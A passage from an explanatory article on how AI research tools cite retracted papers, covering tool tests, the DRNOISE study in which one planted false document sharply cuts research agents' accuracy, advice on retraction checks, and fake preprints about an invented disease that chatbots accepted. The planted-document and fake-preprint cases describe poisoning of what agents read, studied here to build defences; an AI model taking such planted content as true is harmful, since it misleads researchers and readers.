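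ChatGPT's warnings also seem to reflect real information about the papers. None of the three chatbots wrongly called any of 20 unretracted stem cell articles retracted. With only 20 articles tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%, but ChatGPT wasn't flagging every paper in the field.

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* reports the broadest test, which covered nine free tools between June and September 2025. It used five recently retracted papers and the ten most cited retracted papers, which include Wakefield's vaccine paper and the visfatin paper. For each paper, the tools had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarise the paper, state whether it was retracted, and explain why.

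ChatGPT 5 did best, getting the full set of answers right for eight of the 15 papers, but with so few papers its true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The three tools built for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) didn't get a full set right for any paper. The researchers suggest that such tools rely on databases their makers don't update often enough.

The scoring may also have disadvantaged the research tools. A tool that answers only from the papers in its index, as SciSpace's chatbot did in the library's test, can't explain a retraction that those papers don't mention. The study also tested the July 2025 version of Consensus, which may predate that tool's improvement.

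The overview and article-list questions are closer to how people use these tools. On these, SciSpace presented the retracted paper without a warning in eight of 15 cases. Claude, Perplexity, ScienceOS and Consensus each did so in six, both versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in three, and Microsoft Copilot in two. A low count isn't necessarily evidence of caution, because a tool that never found the retracted paper also passed. When the researchers asked each question twice, the rating of Consensus's answer changed a quarter of the time.

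These studies often leave out whether the system could search, which makes it hard to tell a failure of memory from a failure of retrieval:

| Test | Could the systems search? |
|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review's four research tools | Yes |
| Tay's research tools and deep-research modes | Yes |
| The nine free tools | SciSpace, ScienceOS, Consensus and Perplexity could; not reported for the others |
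| Gu's test of ChatGPT | Not reported |
| Yao and colleagues' three chatbots | Not reported |
| McIntosh and Agrawal's ChatGPT examples, October 2026 | Not reported |

ChatGPT was probably able to search during at least part of the stem cell study, since it supplied links for some of the unretracted articles. DeepSeek's 82 answers with invented references look much more like answers from memory.

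### Papers that many people cite

If AI tools favour highly cited papers, they will tend to suggest retracted papers that were influential. The evidence that they favour highly cited papers is indirect. Models are much better at naming the journal of a highly cited paper than that of an uncited one, so they probably recall highly cited papers more easily when suggesting references. Search tools may also count citations when they rank results.

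Tay struggled to get SciSpace and Scite's assistant to use the lesser-known retracted paper, even after searching for its title. Tay suspects that some tools rank retracted papers lower, and that the famous one still appeared because of other signals, such as its more than 40 citations.

The two retracted papers that ChatGPT recommended to McIntosh and Agrawal fit this pattern. Brian Wansink's paper on soy labels, which ChatGPT called "the most directly relevant" study, has 94 citations, 19 of them since its retraction. The TIGIT paper has 529, including 60 since its retraction. Two papers are too few to establish a preference, though, and ChatGPT might have picked them simply because they matched the question.

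The retraction of a famous paper is also easier to find, as it was for Ai2 ScholarQA. The most dangerous papers for an AI tool are therefore probably those that are cited often but whose retractions are rarely discussed. The visfatin paper is one of these, so the overall scores for the nine tools would be more useful alongside results for each paper.

### Research agents and one false document

Deep-research agents plan a series of searches, read what they find and write a report. In Tay's tests, OpenAI's and Gemini's agents mentioned that both papers had been retracted, apparently because they searched the whole web and found Retraction Watch's posts. But Retraction Watch can't cover every retraction, and two papers are a very small sample. Nobody seems to have published a similar test of the agents available in 2026.

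A test with invented business records suggests why an agent might still go wrong. *DRNOISE* (2026) set 100 tasks in which an agent had to combine several documents to find the answer. One task asked which supplier held a valid safety certificate on a certain date and had also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records led to the right supplier, but no single document named it. The researchers then added one ordinary-looking article that named the wrong supplier, and left everything else in place:

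| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

In most of the new errors, the agents gave the false document's answer, even though they had found true records. With the false document present, GPT-5.4 still retrieved at least one true record in every task, but it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and found a complete set of records in only 16 tasks, down from 45. It sometimes gave the false answer after retrieving records that contradicted it.

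The paper includes a simple model of stopping too early. Suppose an agent has found a false answer and needs *m* more steps to refute it. Before each step, it stops with probability *s* and gives the false answer. Its chance of being wrong is:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

If *s* is 20%, an agent that needs one more step is wrong 20% of the time, and one that needs four more is wrong 59%. Checking a retraction could easily take four steps: finding the paper's identifier, looking it up, opening the notice and working out which findings it affects. A tool that attaches the notice to the paper during retrieval removes most of those steps.

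The researchers tested several ways of helping GPT-5.4, using a single run in which it got 12 of the 100 tasks right with the false document present:

| Change | Correct answers with the false document present |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the evidence | 28 |
| Instructions to check summaries against the underlying records | 64 or 67, depending on wording |
| One set of records replaced by a report stating the right answer | 63 |
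| All the true records placed in the prompt | 91 |

The first and last rows come close to the retraction test proposed earlier, which would compare information available on request with information already in the prompt. They differ by 79 percentage points, which strongly supports the view that developers should not rely on an agent to look for retractions.

The drop of 66 to 88 points probably overstates the danger for retracted papers. *DRNOISE* hid the truth in scattered records, while a retraction notice states directly that readers should not rely on a paper. The row with a report stating the right answer is therefore a better guide than the first row. Even with that report, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer in 29 of the 81 tasks it could solve without the false document. Many retraction notices are vaguer than the report, and an agent may find only a review that repeats the retracted claim,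 with no notice attached.

The false document's apparent source made some difference. GPT-5.4 adopted the document's answer in 54% of those 81 tasks when the source was a hedged post on an anonymous forum, compared with 84% for a trade publication and 83% for an official audit report. A retracted paper in a well-known journal is much more like the audit report than the forum post.

### Checking a review properly

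Anyone who uses an AI tool to write a literature review can catch most known retractions with an ordinary lookup. Tay recommends several of these checks to developers, who could build them into their tools:

1. **Match identifiers.** Extract the DOI of every reference and look it up in the Retraction Watch data, which is free through Crossref. Where a reference has no DOI, match the title, authors and year, and confirm the result by hand. The same lookup works for a saved PDF, because software can read the DOI from an unmarked copy. Asking a chatbot to go through the list is a poor substitute, as Metze's test showed, although Thelwall told Retraction Watch that a conscientious author might well try it.

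2. **Read the notice for each match.** The entry may not be a retraction, and if it is, the reason affects whether to drop the claim, cite another source or keep the reference with an explanation.

3. **Check the reviews as well as the single studies.** Run the reference list of every review and guideline that supports an important conclusion through the same lookup. If a review pooled a retracted trial, recalculate the result without it or find a newer review. The University of Stirling's *New*, a notice from its library, describes a search page that now flags articles citing retracted research.

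4. **Check again just before publication.** A review citing the TIGIT paper could have passed a check in spring 2024 and appeared that autumn, after the July retraction.

5. **Report the result.** State the date of the last check, the source of the retraction data, which papers the review excluded and why, and whether any conclusion changed. For papers by AI research systems, Chauhan proposes a similar disclosure, covering the system's sources, its retraction filter and the date its knowledge ends.

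Even if a check finds no retractions, some of the papers may have been retracted, because databases differ in which retractions they list. Ivan Oransky, who cofounded Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that a comprehensive database would take more resources than anyone has, since people have to check the entries by hand. Comparing two sources catches more retractions but also produces more mismatches to resolve.

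### A score that can hide the problem

Chauhan proposes a simple way to score how well an AI system handles retractions:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

A review with 40 supporting citations, two of them to retracted papers it doesn't flag, scores:

1 − 2 ÷ 40 = 0.95

The score is easy to calculate and doesn't punish a system for discussing a retraction openly. But 0.95 looks like a good mark, whatever the two papers contribute. Here are two imaginary reviews of a blood pressure drug, each with three trials behind its main conclusion:

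| | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged retracted papers | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Where they appear | Among eight references for a background statement | Among the three trials behind the main conclusion |
| Overall score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Score for the main conclusion alone | 1 | 1 − 2 ÷ 3 = 0.33 |

Removing the retracted papers would barely affect review A, while review B would be left with one trial. Adding 40 more sound references on side issues would improve review B's score to 0.975 without fixing anything.

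A system can also get a perfect score while repeating retracted claims. Chauhan's formula gives a score of 1 to an answer with no citations, even if the model repeats a retracted finding from its training data. It also gives 1 to an article that takes the omega-3 claim from a review and cites only the review.

Ordinary topics hardly test a system. If two in every 1,000 papers are retracted, a system that ignores retractions would still score about 0.998 on average. A review with 40 references would have a 92% chance (0.998^40) of citing no retracted paper, so most of the system's reviews would score a perfect 1. Chauhan recognises that the high average isn't reassuring and considers the score informative mainly for disputed or fraud-prone topics.

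Scoring each main conclusion separately would fix the biggest weakness. A benchmark could also remove the retracted papers and check whether the remaining evidence still supports what the system wrote. This check would penalise review B heavily and review A hardly at all, and it would reward systems for keeping conclusions that other studies support.

### Whether AI-written papers feed retracted claims back

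Researchers increasingly use AI tools to write about the literature, and later tools will search and learn from the resulting publications. Chauhan worries that this could make weak evidence look strong. Suppose three AI-written reviews each rely on the same retracted trial, whose data were false. Another tool might then cite the three reviews as independent support.

Parts of this loop have already happened. In the tests, AI tools passed on retracted findings without a warning. Unchecked AI output has also got into papers. Chauhan cites counts by GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI writing. GPTZero reported 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and more than 50 in submissions to another conference, ICLR 2026. The invented references show that authors and reviewers let AI errors through, but not that retracted claims got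 back into papers the same way.

The invented disease bixonimania comes closest to a complete loop. Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues posted fake preprints about it to see whether AI systems would treat it as real, and chatbots did. Anyone who read the preprints should have realised they were fake. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, they credited funding from a Galactic Triad and thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise.

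*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted the paper. The newsletter aicentral reports that the retraction followed an inquiry from *Nature*, and that Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who use AI tools to compile references without checking them.

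That explanation is plausible, but people copied references they hadn't read long before chatbots existed. The case shows that false preprints can reach both chatbots and a journal article, but not that the article got the claim from a chatbot or that a later model learned it from the article. The preprints were also made up, and there was no earlier retraction for anyone to miss.

As the story spread, a viral thread exaggerated it by claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. According to aicentral, that number was OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

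Nobody has traced a retracted claim from an AI tool into a published paper and then into another AI system's answers. Researchers could look for the first step by comparing papers whose authors disclose using AI for the literature review with other papers from the same journal and year. If the tools are making the problem worse, the AI-assisted papers should cite more work that had been retracted before submission.

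Chauhan's estimate of how much AI systems amplify bias is an assumption, and it concerns the literature's excess of positive results more than retractions. It assigns a multiplier to each of three stages:

1.4 (retrieval) × 1.3 (writing) × 1.2 (automated evaluation) = 2.18

Chauhan bases the numbers loosely on studies of related problems, such as researchers' failure to publish null results and AI summaries that overstate findings, and acknowledges that nobody measured them in a working AI research system. Setting all three multipliers to 1.1 gives a product of 1.33, which Chauhan takes to mean that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact values. But the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the product can't fall below 1 and the model can't represent a system that corrects the literature it uses.

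For retractions, software could be such a system. Consensus went from citing 18 of the 21 retracted papers to citing five, which is a retrieval multiplier of 0.28. Purely as an illustration, combining that with Chauhan's other two figures gives:

0.28 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 0.44

One good check could outweigh considerable distortion elsewhere.

Human authors set a low standard for flagging retractions. In the stem cell test, ChatGPT mentioned the retraction in about 62% of the answers that used a retracted article, while only 5.4% of the post-retraction citations in Hsiao and Schneider's study did so. The comparison favours ChatGPT, because each question pointed to a particular article and a sentence in a paper usually doesn't. But a program can check all 200 references in a review for retractions every time, even if it often finds none, and few authors would do that by hand.

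A reference check won't catch flawed papers that no journal has retracted, such as most of the Asemi trials that Avenell and colleagues reported. Oransky and others want AI tools to have more context for judging such papers, including the journals' peer reviews and critical comments from PubPeer. These would be harder to use than a retraction flag, because a tool would have to judge whether the critics were right.
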